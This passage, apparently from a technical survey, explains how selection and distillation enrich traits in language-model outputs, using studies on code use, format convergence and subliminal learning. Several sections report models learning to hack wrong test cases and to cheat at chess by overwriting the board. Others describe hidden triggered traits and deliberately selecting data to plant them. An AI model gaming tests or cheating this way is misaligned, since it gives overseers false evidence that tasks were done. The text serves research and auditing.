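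van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues (2025), in *Code Evolution Graphs*, provide evidence for both causes. They measured code that language models wrote for three optimization tasks. More complex programs scored better on two of them, so selection should have favored complexity there. On the third, finding short routes through a set of cities, simpler programs scored better. Code still became more complex as that search went on. Selection for the score would have pushed the other way, so the language model's habit of adding code is the likelier cause. *LLM-Meta-SR* (2025) also reports bloat in this kind of search and adds a method to control it, but attributes the problem to language models' tendency to write overly long code.

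A language model can also make programs uniform without selection. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked models to alter a program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the changes returned to a program structure that had already appeared. Traditional random mutation did not converge in a comparable way. An auditor therefore cannot conclude that the evaluator preferred a form just because all the programs in a search share it.

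There is even less clean evidence for tree search over a language model's reasoning. In published systems, researchers usually rely on learned value estimates, as Giannone and colleagues do, and report accuracy without tracking side traits such as notation or length. The compounding described above follows from the arithmetic of selection, but its size in working systems is largely unmeasured.

### What to check in a search

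Outputs from one search may all descend from the same first step, so even a hundred of them can amount to a single observation of an early trait. An operator should therefore run many searches from the beginning and treat each search as one observation. If the trait's rate among first steps is known to be 10% and each search ends with one lineage, about 30 searches give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 29%. If the trait dominates some searches and is absent from others, but its average rate across searches stays near 10%, the likely explanation is drift or chance hitchhiking.

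At each depth of the search, the operator should measure the trait's share of the candidates immediately before and after pruning, and log which first step each survivor came from. Repeated rises at pruning point to selection, while rises as the generator extends the prefixes point to the generator's own tendencies, which the Price equation counts as transmission. The log also shows when all survivors share the same first step, after which widening the search cannot bring back alternatives to a trait introduced in that step.

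The operator can compare the search with a version that uses the same numbers of continuations and survivors but chooses the survivors at random. Both versions should pick their final output at random from the survivors, because choosing the best one would add another round of selection. The random version shows what the generator and drift produce on their own. Drift makes individual searches unpredictable, so the comparison has to use averages. Telling 10% from 29% takes about 65 searches of each kind.

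Even if the final answer key is perfect, the value estimates that guided the pruning may have favored a style. Giannone and colleagues tested their reward model by completing partial solutions many times and comparing each score with the share of completions that were correct. An operator can run the same test on partial solutions with and without the trait. If partial solutions with equal success rates get different scores depending on the trait, the value estimate is biased, and at least part of the trait's enrichment comes from a scoring error.

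## Rejection sampling and repeated training on accepted outputs

Best-of-N and tree search leave the generator unchanged, so every request starts from the same mix of outputs. If a developer instead trains the generator on its own accepted outputs, the next round of selection starts from a generator that already shows more of the trait, and the cycle can repeat. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (Deng, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *rejection sampling fine-tuning* for training a model on the outputs that rejection sampling keeps.

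### How the odds change in each round

Suppose a share p of the generator's outputs has the trait. Let A be the share of outputs with the trait that pass, and B the share of outputs without it that pass. Then a fraction pA of all outputs pass and have the trait, and a fraction (1 − p)B pass without it. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of the trait among accepted outputs:

odds after = pA / ((1 − p)B) = odds before × A/B.

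Selection therefore multiplies the odds by A/B, the *pass ratio*. In the running example, 67% of dense solutions and 25% of plain ones are correct, so the pass ratio is 2.67. The odds of dense notation rise from 36:64 to 60:40, which matches the 60% share we found by counting.

If the newly trained model uses dense notation as often as its training data did, and dense solutions remain correct 67% of the time and plain ones 25%, then each round that samples from the newly trained model multiplies the odds of dense notation by 2.67 again.

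| Rounds of selection and training | Dense notation | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 40% |
| 1 | 60% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 58% |
| 3 | 91% | 63% |
| 5 | 99% | 66% |

Repeated training can raise the share of dense notation above 60%, but selecting from the original generator can't, whether by best-of-N with random tie-breaking or by collecting more accepted solutions.

The pass ratio is more convenient than the slope here because it doesn't depend on how common the trait is. In the table, the slope falls from 0.40 to 0.27 after two rounds even though neither pass rate has changed. The ratio also gives the number of rounds a trait needs to reach a given level: log(target odds / starting odds) / log(A/B). A trait that appears in one output in a thousand reaches half of all outputs after about 26 rounds if its pass ratio is 1.3, and after about 140 if the ratio is 1.05.

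Both assumptions can fail. The trained model may pick up more or less of the trait than its data contains, or traits the data doesn't show, as the section on distillation explains. Training also changes the pass rates. If it made dense solutions correct 90% of the time and plain ones 80%, the pass ratio would fall to 1.13 and the notation would spread much more slowly.

### Code in mathematical answers

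Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, measured how often several models' answers were correct with and without code on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote Python code in 65.0% of its answers, although it could not run it. It also wrote the program's supposed output, which a user could mistake for the result of a real calculation. An operator might therefore want the model to do this less, but 60.9% of its answers with code were correct, a far higher rate than for its answers without code.

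In the paper's first version, the text gives the accuracy of answers without code as 28.0%, but a table gives it as 35.0%. The text appears to be right, because the paper's counts of individual answers imply that 49 of 175 were correct, which is 28.0%. That figure is also consistent with the model's overall accuracy of 49.4%, whereas 35.0% would make it 51.8%. The table may mistakenly show the share of answers without code, which is also 35.0%.

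With the 28.0% figure, keeping only correct answers raises the share with code from 65% to 80%, and three rounds would raise it to 95%. (With 35.0%, the results would be 76% and 91%.) The same calculation for the other models that wrote code gives:

| Generator | Answers with code | Correct with code | Correct without code | Pass ratio | Code after one round | Code after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
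| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | 2.18 | 80% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | 3.06 | 78% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | 0.65 | 88% | 76% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | 0.53 | 96% | 88% |

The questions and the answer key are the same in every row, yet selection makes code more common in the two mathematics models and rarer in the two general ones. An operator therefore can't learn whether code will become more or less common by studying the judge. The last two rows are less certain than the first two because Qwen2.5-7B wrote only 39 answers without code and OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote only 10, of which four were correct.

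These pass rates compare answers to different questions, so code could look helpful only because the model used it on easier ones. Shao and colleagues tested this by making models begin every answer with a sentence saying they would use Python. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. If the model had normally reserved code for easy questions, its accuracy when made to use code on every question should have been below 60.9%. Code therefore seems to help this model answer correctly.

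Forcing Qwen2.5-7B to use code lowered its accuracy from 41.6% to 22.2%, but this result is weaker evidence about the effect of code because the model already used code in 92% of its answers. Even if every answer that switched to code had become wrong, accuracy would have fallen only to 37%, so most of the loss must have come from the forced opening.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on Qwen2.5-7B in *Mirage or Method?* because they followed the model through training. In their tests before training, it used code in 89% of its answers to the same 500 problems. After 300 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, it used code in 12%. With random rewards, code use instead rose slightly, to 94%. The fall therefore depended on what the reward favored, and it matched the direction the pass ratio predicts.

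Rewarding correctness may not have been the only reason code use fell. It also fell, to 28%, when Wu and colleagues rewarded answers that matched particular wrong labels. Shao and colleagues suggest that such labels are often close to the truth, and that a model must still reason to a definite answer to match one. If so, rewarding these matches would favor prose for some of the same reasons as rewarding correct answers.

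Selection can't act on a trait that never appears, since multiplying zero odds by any factor still gives zero. In Wu and colleagues' tests on two sets of reasoning puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote no code before training and wrote it in at most 0.8% of its answers afterwards, whichever reward they used.

### How training changes the pass rates

The pass ratio predicts that Qwen2.5-Math-7B will use more and more code if training rewards correct answers. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, code use did rise sharply at first, but then it gradually fell. The paper's counts for the 500 test problems show why:

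| | Before training | After 150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with code | 65% | 47% |
| Correct with code | 61% | 74% |
| Correct without code | 28% | 82% |
| Pass ratio | 2.18 | 0.90 |
| Slope of code on correctness | +0.30 | −0.12 |

Training improved the model's prose answers far more than its answers with code. Answers with code were originally correct more often, by 33 percentage points, but by step 150 prose answers were ahead by 8 points. The standard error of the new gap is about 4 points, so its exact size is uncertain, but the original advantage for code had clearly disappeared.

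After training, the model solved a net 144 more problems than before. Just over half of this gain, 76 problems, came from questions on which its answer format did not change, with 62 from questions it answered in prose both times and 14 from those it answered in code both times. The rest came from questions on which it switched format, with 36 from switches from prose to code and 32 from switches from code to prose.

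A slope or pass ratio measured before training thus predicts only the first rounds. An operator who measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B once would have expected code to dominate the outputs, and a check early in training would have seemed to confirm this. Operators should remeasure both pass rates on the current model before each round, or every few dozen steps in reinforcement learning.

### When code spreads under random rewards

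The early rise in code use also happened when correctness played no part in the reward, so it is not clear evidence of selection. Shao and colleagues rewarded answers at random, with a probability of one half, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's code use eventually reached 95.6%. Its accuracy rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards have no covariance with any trait on average, so under the Price equation the rise in code use counts as transmission, which covers everything in training other than selection.

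Researchers disagree about the cause. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute it to *clipping*, GRPO's limit on how far an update can change the probability of a piece of text. They argue that clipping favors habits the model already has, even when the rewards carry no information. Without clipping, random rewards produced no reliable improvement, although results varied widely between runs. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping alone provides no useful learning signal.

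Another explanation is that Qwen's original training data included the test problems. But Wu and colleagues found that random rewards also helped on some puzzles that neither of their models seemed to have seen. They think random rewards work when a model is already good at a task. Gupta and Joshi note that the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, and they consider the question open.

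Whatever the cause, the later difference between the runs shows that the reward had an effect. After 150 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in 82% of its answers under random rewards, 47% under correct rewards, and 93% when the reward required only that an answer appear in a box.

### Models trained from scratch on known data

Alibaba has not published Qwen's training data, so outsiders can only guess where its habits come from. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on mixtures of public mathematics data. Three of their datasets contain solutions in recognizable formats. TinyGSM solutions are Python functions that all have the same name, OpenMathInstruct1 solutions put code between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 solutions are in prose. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on grade-school problems,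 with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

The reward ignored format, but in every mixture the models came to favor one format and mostly or entirely dropped the others. A 150-million-parameter model trained on all three datasets switched entirely to TinyGSM's format during its first pass through the problems, which was also when its accuracy rose fastest. By the end of training, however, when given 64 attempts at each problem, it solved slightly fewer problems at least once. This is consistent with a loss of variety, since the model may be able to solve some problems only in a format that is worse on average.

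In most runs, the format that was most accurate at the start took over, as the odds update predicts. This format was not always the most common at first. One model initially used OpenMathInstruct1's format for 62% of its solutions and TinyGSM's for 28%, but TinyGSM's was more accurate and became dominant.

Some results contradict the prediction. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in that model's original training data, the new model started with a similar mix of formats, and TinyGSM's was again more accurate. But the model converged on OpenMathInstruct1's format, and its accuracy fell. Selection by an accurate judge would have favored TinyGSM, so something else in training must have outweighed it. This happened with PPO, the algorithm used in the main experiments, and also with GRPO, so the failure isn't specific to one algorithm. Both runs started from the same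 mixture, though, so they count as only one example.

Larger models also departed from the prediction, but with better results. A one-billion-parameter model trained on all three datasets was initially most accurate in TinyGSM's format and used prose least often. It still shifted towards prose and ended up more accurate than the smaller model. Zhao and colleagues think larger models are better able to solve problems in prose. The shift may have happened because prose improved faster than code during training and overtook it, as it did in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

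Even details with no effect on the answer became more uniform. Zhao and colleagues trained one model only on TinyGSM, whose programs begin by repeating the question between quotation marks. At first the model used both single and double marks, but during reinforcement learning it settled on one kind. Python treats the two alike, so the choice can't have made the programs more correct. The kind the model settled on may have been more common in better programs in the training data, or it may have spread by chance, like the hitchhiking traits in tree search, and a single run can't show which.

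### What a KL penalty does

A KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its original outputs, can preserve some of the formats that training would otherwise eliminate. With a coefficient β of 0.001, the model trained on all three datasets ended up using only TinyGSM's format. With β = 0.01, it still used mostly that format but kept some prose. Its accuracy on a single attempt was about the same as with 0.001, and the number of problems it could solve within 64 attempts no longer fell. Removing the penalty gave results similar to those with 0.001.

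It may seem surprising that any format disappeared despite the KL penalty. As an earlier section explained, the best possible model under such a penalty multiplies the original probability of every correct answer to a prompt by the same factor. The formats should therefore keep the proportions they had among the original model's correct answers, so dense notation in the running example would stop at 60%.

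A small model can't learn exactly which of its answers are correct, though, and may find it much easier to change its format. Suppose it can change only how often it uses each of two formats, and one is more accurate by d. The best it can do is multiply the odds of that format by

e^(d/β).

If the accuracy gap is 3 percentage points, this factor is about 20 with β = 0.01 and about 10¹³ with β = 0.001. A weak penalty therefore hardly restrains the choice of format, even when the formats differ only slightly in accuracy. The calculation is idealized because real training also improves accuracy within each format.

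With GRPO, the model converged on TinyGSM's format even at β = 0.01. Zhao and colleagues suggest this happened because their GRPO setup adds the penalty to the training loss, while their PPO setup subtracts it from the reward.

### Restarting from the original model

Zhao and colleagues also tested *expert iteration*, a form of repeated rejection sampling. In each round, the current model wrote 64 solutions to every training problem. The researchers kept the correct solutions, removed duplicates, and fine-tuned the original model, not the current one, on what remained. After three rounds, the 150-million-parameter models had shifted only modestly towards TinyGSM's format. They were also less accurate than models trained with PPO. One model that reached 60% accuracy with PPO stayed below 45% with expert iteration.

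Zhao and colleagues suspect that restarting from the original model kept the formats mixed. This is plausible if fine-tuning transfers only part of the shift in the data to the model. Suppose each round moves the log-odds of dense notation in the model being trained halfway to those in the accepted outputs. With the running example's pass ratio of 2.67, training the latest model each time raises the share of dense notation from 36% to 71% after three rounds and 99% after ten. Restarting from the original model gives 57% after three rounds and never more than 60%, because each round discards the previous round's training.

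Restarting would not help if fine-tuning reproduced the accepted data completely. Each new model would then show the trait as often as its training data did, whichever model the developer started from, and the odds of the trait would compound as before.

Other differences may also have weakened the shift. Expert iteration drew new solutions only three times, whereas PPO drew them after every batch of 64 prompts, so a format's advantage had far fewer chances to compound in expert iteration. Removing duplicates may have reduced the share of solutions in TinyGSM's format if its short programs repeated one another more often than prose solutions did. For example, if 20 correct programs include only 5 distinct ones, while 10 correct prose solutions are all different, removing duplicates lowers the programs' share from 67% to 33%. The experiment didn't separate these effects from the effect of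 restarting.

### Selection between prompts

Rejection sampling can enrich a trait in the training data even if the trait has no link to correctness on any prompt. This happens when the trait is more common on easy prompts, because easy prompts supply more accepted answers. Suppose a generator answers equal numbers of easy and hard prompts:

| | Correct | Answers with the trait | Share of accepted answers |
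|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts | 90% | 40% | 90% |
| Hard prompts | 10% | 10% | 10% |

On each kind of prompt, correct and wrong answers have the trait equally often, so the slope within prompts is zero. Before selection, 25% of all answers have the trait. Among accepted answers, the share is 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 10% = 37%. This rise of 12 percentage points comes entirely from selection between prompts. Best-of-N would leave the share at 25% because it returns one answer per prompt.

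Prompts often differ this much. Deng and colleagues sampled solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct for a large set of math problems. The model almost always solved about 40% of the problems and almost never solved about 18%. If it solved the remaining 42% half the time on average, the easiest 40% would supply about two-thirds of the accepted solutions.

The operator can remove this effect by keeping one accepted answer per prompt, chosen at random. In the example, easy and hard prompts then contribute equally, and the trait's frequency returns to 25%. This works only if nearly every prompt has an accepted answer. With 16 attempts per prompt, 19% of the hard prompts have none and drop out of the data, which leaves the trait's frequency at 26.5%. With 64 attempts, almost none drop out.

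Keeping one answer per prompt does not affect selection within prompts. If correct answers to a given prompt use dense notation more often than wrong ones, a randomly chosen correct answer is also more likely to use it.

GRPO avoids this kind of selection because it compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so an easy prompt gets no extra weight just because most of its answers are correct. Prompts with both correct and incorrect answers determine which traits GRPO favors, so an operator predicting its effect should measure the slope on those prompts.

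How much selection between prompts affects the trained model depends on how well the model learns to distinguish easy prompts from hard ones. A model that distinguished them perfectly would use the trait 40% of the time on easy prompts and 10% on hard ones, as the generator did. Its average over the original prompts would still be 25%, even though 37% of its training data had the trait. A model that could not tell easy prompts from hard ones would use the trait 37% of the time on both. The operator can find out which case is closer to the truth by testing the generator and the trained model on the same fixed set of prompts and reporting the results for easy and hard prompts separately.

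## Distillation into a student model

A judge that scores only a teacher's answers leaves much of the training text unchecked. The student model also learns from the reasoning before the answers, the wording, and sometimes statistical patterns that no reader would notice. It can therefore acquire an unwanted trait even when every training answer is right and none shows the trait.

In the Price equation, this effect is part of the transmission term, E[w ΔT]. Suppose 28% of a teacher's programs cheat on their tests, and a perfect filter removes them all. Selection then contributes −28 percentage points. If the trained student cheats 15% of the time, transmission contributes +15 points, the rise from 0% in the selected programs. To tell whether the data caused the cheating, an operator has to compare the 15% with the student's rate before training, which may have been just as high, and with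 the rate of a control student trained on similar data without the suspected cause.

The form of distillation also matters. In *logit distillation*, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigned to many possible next tokens (words or parts of words), including tokens the teacher didn't write. A judge that scores finished answers never evaluates those unwritten tokens.

### Honest programs that taught a model to cheat

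In 2025, the AI safety researcher Ariana Azarbal and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to cheat on tests from examples that never do so. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini programming problems with the test cases included in the prompt. One test case in each problem was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating that input as a special case. The researchers called such a program a hack. The experiment had four steps:

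1. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case the wrong ones. With this prompt, 28% of its programs were hacks.
2. The researchers used best-of-10 sampling, with a language model as judge, to choose honest programs. They then removed any remaining hacks, which left 146 examples.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples after deleting the prompt that encouraged hacking. A control model trained on honest examples with that prompt still in place.
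4. They tested both models on new problems of the same kind.

The model trained without the prompt hacked significantly more often than the original GPT-4o-mini. The control hacked less often than the original, as expected after training on honest programs.

The likely cause is the reasoning the model wrote before each program. In the training examples, 50% of these passages mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% identified a test as wrong. In one example, a test expected the smallest of 10, 20 and 0 to be 20. The reasoning noted the mistake and mentioned possibly adding a condition to get around it, but the program just returned the smallest number. When Azarbal checked ten passages at random, two resembled this example, one was borderline and seven looked innocent.

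Selection probably didn't put this reasoning in the data. Talk of working around a test should be more common before hacks than before honest programs, so removing the hacks should have made it rarer. The reasoning came from the system prompt in the first step. Because that prompt was then deleted, the model learned to reason this way in response to an ordinary request. The experiment is therefore an example of transmission working against selection, not of enrichment.

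One commenter suggested that the reasoning could outweigh the honest programs because GPT-4o-mini already wrote honest programs most of the time, so training on more of them changed little. The model had rarely reasoned about passing wrong tests, so training changed its reasoning more, and a model tends to write programs that match its reasoning.

This explanation fits the results for other models. Azarbal and colleagues trained three more OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's programs. GPT-4o hacked more often afterwards, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already had high hack rates, hacked less often. For those two, the honest endings were the less familiar part of the examples. Even so, every model hacked more after training without the prompt than after training with it.

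### Objections to the experiment

A few missed hacks are unlikely to explain the result, although some readers doubted that the filter had removed every hack. The judge did miss two or three, which Azarbal found and removed by reading many of the examples and searching for words such as "incorrect" and "test". The researchers had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and no judge was needed.

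Another worry was that the filter had changed the mix of problems. If it dropped the problems where hacking was most likely, the remaining examples would pair talk of hacking with problems where hacking makes little sense. Azarbal replied that best-of-10 usually found an honest program even for problems with high hack rates. If the hack rate on a problem is 28%, all ten programs are hacks about three times in a million. At 90%, this happens 35% of the time, so the filter could still have dropped some of the problems with the highest hack rates.

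Critics also questioned a comparison by Azarbal and colleagues, who reported that training on honest examples without the prompt led to nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks alone. The ordinary training kept the prompt, so the model could learn to hack only when told to. When the researchers removed the prompt from the all-hack examples too, the model hacked more than in any other condition, so honest examples did less harm than hacks when neither set included the prompt.

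Nobody trained a model on the programs without the reasoning, which is the most important gap in the evidence. If such a model did not hack, that would show that the reasoning had transmitted the hacking. Azarbal agreed that this test would be valuable, and one commenter predicted that most of the effect would vanish. The evidence also covers only one coding task and its multiple-choice version, and the researchers doubt that this mechanism explains why today's commercial models hack. A later paper, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, confirms that removing encouragement to misbehave from the prompt before training strongly induces misbehavior, and uses the opposite prompt change as a defense (see the section on defenses that change the generator).

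Alex Turner, who mentored the project, took the result as evidence that training strengthens whatever computations led to a rewarded answer. A commenter pointed out that this combines two claims. Training on a passage of reasoning clearly makes similar passages more likely. It doesn't necessarily strengthen the internal computation that produced the passage, because training favors whichever computation can most easily produce the same words. The experiment supports the first claim, but it doesn't show that a student inherits a teacher's motives.

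### Traits that spread through unrelated text

A teacher can also pass on a trait through text with no visible connection to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and named it *subliminal learning*. In their best-known experiment, they told a teacher in its system prompt that it loved owls, then had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers named owls as its favorite animal more often. The researchers found the same effect with computer code. They also trained students on the step-by-step reasoning of a misaligned teacher. These students became misaligned too, even though the researchers had kept only examples with correct answers.

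Later experiments extended the result from simple preferences to skills and cheating. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) altered a Qwen model so that it cheated in nearly every game of a chess test, for example by overwriting the position on the board. They then had the altered model write 100,000 number sequences and trained three copies of the original model on them by logit distillation. These students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Control students, trained on numbers from the original model or from randomly altered models, tried in at most 7.3%. Transmission accounts for the whole increase, because the number sequences contained no examples of cheating at chess.

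In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer 11,000 ordinary requests, excluding any with words related to counting or spelling. A student trained on those answers improved at letter counting from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same requests, scored 26.6%. This experiment is closer to normal practice because the student trained on text rather than probabilities.

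A trait can also pass to the student together with the condition that triggers it, which makes the trait harder for an auditor to find. One of the teachers answered in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. After logit distillation on its number sequences, students answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and never for other prompts. When a student trained only on the written numbers, the rate peaked at 17% and required a training set 50 times as large.

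### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, a student moves towards its teacher no matter what inputs it trains on. A version of the argument for squared error takes only a few lines.

Let θ₀ be the weights that teacher and student both start from. The teacher takes a small training step Δ that strengthens the trait, so its weights become θ₀ + Δ. The student then takes one step to match the teacher's outputs on some input x. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs on x with respect to the weights, evaluated at θ₀. For a small Δ, the two models' outputs differ by JΔ. Gradient descent with learning rate η therefore changes the student's weights by

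student's step = η JᵀJΔ.

To see whether this step points in the teacher's direction, take its inner product with Δ:

(η JᵀJΔ) · Δ = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

If the teacher's step changed its outputs on x (JΔ ≠ 0), the student moves towards the teacher. Otherwise, it gets neither closer nor further away. If the teacher's step was a gradient step on some measure of error L, so that Δ = −ε∇L, the student's step changes L by about −(η/ε)‖JΔ‖². Imitating the teacher on x therefore also makes the student better at whatever the teacher was learning, even if x is unrelated to it.

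The same inequality holds for each input, so choosing which inputs to keep can't reverse it. Filtering a teacher's answers to a single prompt is different, because the student then imitates only the answers that passed. A filter that removes visible signs of the trait may push the student the other way, as the control in the hacking experiment shows.

The argument assumes that both models start from the same weights and take one small step. If the student starts elsewhere, its own derivatives replace Jᵀ in the formula, and the inner product can be negative. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the proof gives no guarantee for a long training run once the teacher has moved far from the shared start. As the teacher's change grows, the student at first gets a clearer signal, but it may then recover a smaller fraction of that signal.

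Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied subliminal learning over many training steps in small networks that recognize handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognize digits using the first ten. The student saw only random noise and learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs. Across 100 runs, the student recognized an average of 55% of real digits, compared with about 10% for guessing.

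At each step, the researchers compared the direction that best matched the teacher's extra outputs with the direction that best improved digit recognition. The two were nearly at right angles on average, but they agreed slightly on 78% of steps. This small agreement caused the student to learn digit recognition: when the researchers removed the shared part from every step, the student matched the extra outputs just as well but recognized only 10% of digits. Without this removal, accuracy ranged from 26% to 76% across runs, so one distillation run is a poor guide to the next.

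### What the text carries

In language models, the signal seems to lie in a small number of *divergence tokens*, positions at which teachers with different traits would write different tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that excluding these tokens from training removed most of the effect. Students still learned a preference for an animal without the numbers linked to its name, which is evidence against an earlier theory that making a linked number more likely also makes the animal's name more likely.

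*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how a student model can pick up a preference from numbers written by another model. A *steering vector* is a fixed set of values added to a model's internal activity to shift its behavior towards a trait. The researchers found that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts on a model much like a steering vector. The vector also changes which numbers the model writes, in ways specific to that model. A student built from the same model can reproduce those numbers by learning a similar vector, which makes it favor cats too.

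They tested this by removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote numbers under the same prompt, and the students then showed almost none of the preference. They also used the vectors to predict which preferences would spread. Among 16 animals, the ones students came to prefer were generally those whose vector could change the original model's stated favorite. The vector had no effect for four animals, and no student learned to prefer them. An operator who suspects a particular trait could test its vector in the same way before distilling.

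Steering vectors don't explain every case. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, a skill the original model lacked. After logit distillation on unrelated text, the student explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. A steering vector optimized for the task did as well as the student on inputs like those in training, but on inputs between them it explained only 11% of the variation, compared with the student's 29%.

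This result also challenges the suggestion in lecture notes from MIT that hidden signals only strengthen tendencies a model already has, though that still seems right for most known cases. When a student trained on the teacher's written text instead of its probabilities, it learned the required format but couldn't predict the outputs at all.

The trait a student acquires may differ from the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes develop preferences similar but not identical to the teacher's, so an auditor should test for related traits too. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* notes that if a teacher loves owls and its student mentions owls more often, the student may have acquired the preference or only a tendency to bring up owls. The same ambiguity would arise for a motive.

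### Replications and failures

Attempts to reproduce subliminal learning have had mixed results. Africa and Mani planned to study it but gave up because fewer than 20% of 25 training runs produced a measurable preference. This is weak evidence against hidden signals. They describe their training data as 50 examples in which "owl" was openly given as the answer to a question about a favorite animal, so their setup may not have tested hidden signals.

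Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case that the effect is fragile in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices instead of changing all its weights, and its *rank* sets their size. Before training, a Qwen model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training, it did so in 50% at rank 32, but in only 1% at rank 2 and 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights, and they never found it in Llama 3.1.

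The effect also depended on the system prompt. The rank-32 student named wolves in 50% of answers with the system prompt it was trained on, but in 13% without one. An auditor who tests a student without that prompt could therefore miss the trait.

Another group has since shown that the pattern with rank arose because Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate for every rank. When the group set the learning rate separately for each rank, models trained at low ranks learned the preference from 10,000 examples, and models at every rank learned it from 250,000. Training all the weights also worked, but needed up to a million examples. Repeating the same 10,000 examples 40 times was less effective than two passes through 25,800 different ones. So the failures with small datasets are weak evidence that a preference won't transfer when a developer distills millions of answers.

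That group also found that the probability of the word "cat" rose steadily from the start of training, while the model's sampled answers didn't mention cats for about a thousand steps. Sampling settings that exclude unlikely words can hide a trait this way, so an auditor should measure probabilities as well as counting answers that show the trait.

Most studies agree that student and teacher need the same base model. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on the letter-counting teacher's answers, and it scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. Direct training raised its score to 81%, so it could learn the task. Blank and colleagues attribute such failures to differences in how models represent the same concept. In their tests, a model's steering vector helped it predict its own numbers but not another model's.

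Hidden traits can sometimes pass between model families when the training text is more varied than numbers. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that normal-looking text spread positive feelings about Catholicism, New York City and Stalin, among other subjects, from one family to another. Ordinary prose can contain more associations that any model can learn, even after a filter has removed direct references. Using a student from another family therefore reduces the risk of hidden transmission but doesn't eliminate it.

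In *on-policy distillation*, the student trains on text it writes itself, and the teacher only scores each token. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment still spreads from teacher to student. The teacher determined which tasks and subjects showed the strongest misalignment, and how much of it the student inherited depended on the data.

### Selecting ordinary data for a hidden effect

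Selection can also create a hidden signal in text that no biased teacher wrote. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* introduced a method for this called *logit-linear selection*. It starts with ordinary preference data, in which each prompt x has a better response y⁺ and a worse response y⁻. A model scores each pair with and without a system prompt s that describes a trait:

score = log[P(y⁺ | x, s) / P(y⁻ | x, s)] − log[P(y⁺ | x) / P(y⁻ | x)].

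A pair scores highly if the trait prompt makes the model favor the better response more strongly. The developer keeps only the highest-scoring pairs and trains a student on them without the trait prompt. In one replication, a student trained on the top 5% of pairs from a large existing dataset learned to favor owls.

Such a signal can be undetectable in any single example but detectable across many, because weak correlations add up. Suppose the trait shifts some property of each example by 0.02 standard deviations. Averaged over 10,000 examples, the property has a standard error of 0.01 standard deviations, so the shift is twice the standard error. Over a million examples, it is 20 times the standard error.

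An accurate judge could select for a hidden signal by accident. The quantity log P(y | x, s) − log P(y | x) measures how much a trait prompt s raises the log-probability of an answer y, and an operator can treat it as a trait. If correct answers score higher on this measure than wrong ones, selecting correct answers raises its average by its slope against quality times the gain in quality, as with any other trait.

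Accidental selection would usually have a much weaker effect than deliberate selection. Keeping the top 5% of a normal distribution raises its average by about 2.06 standard deviations. If the hidden measure instead has a correlation of 0.05 with correctness and 40% of answers are correct, keeping all the correct answers raises its average by only 0.06 standard deviations, about a thirtieth as much. To make up for this with more data alone, the dataset would have to be roughly 1,100 times as large. The published experiments selected for the trait on purpose, so it is an open question whether accidental shifts of this size change a student's behavior.

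### Telling the routes apart

A student can thus acquire an unwanted trait through readable reasoning, through hidden traces of its teacher, or because selection enriched the trait in the training set. Each route calls for a different comparison:

| Route | Comparison that isolates it | Closest experiment so far |
|---|---|---|
| Readable reasoning | Train one student on full examples and another on the same answers without the reasoning | Azarbal's hacking experiment, which lacks the answer-only student |
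| Hidden traces | Have teachers with and without the trait answer the same unrelated prompts, and train a student on each set | Number sequences from the chess teacher and its controls |
| Enrichment | Train one student on the selected examples and another on a random sample of the same size | Logit-linear selection from existing preference data |

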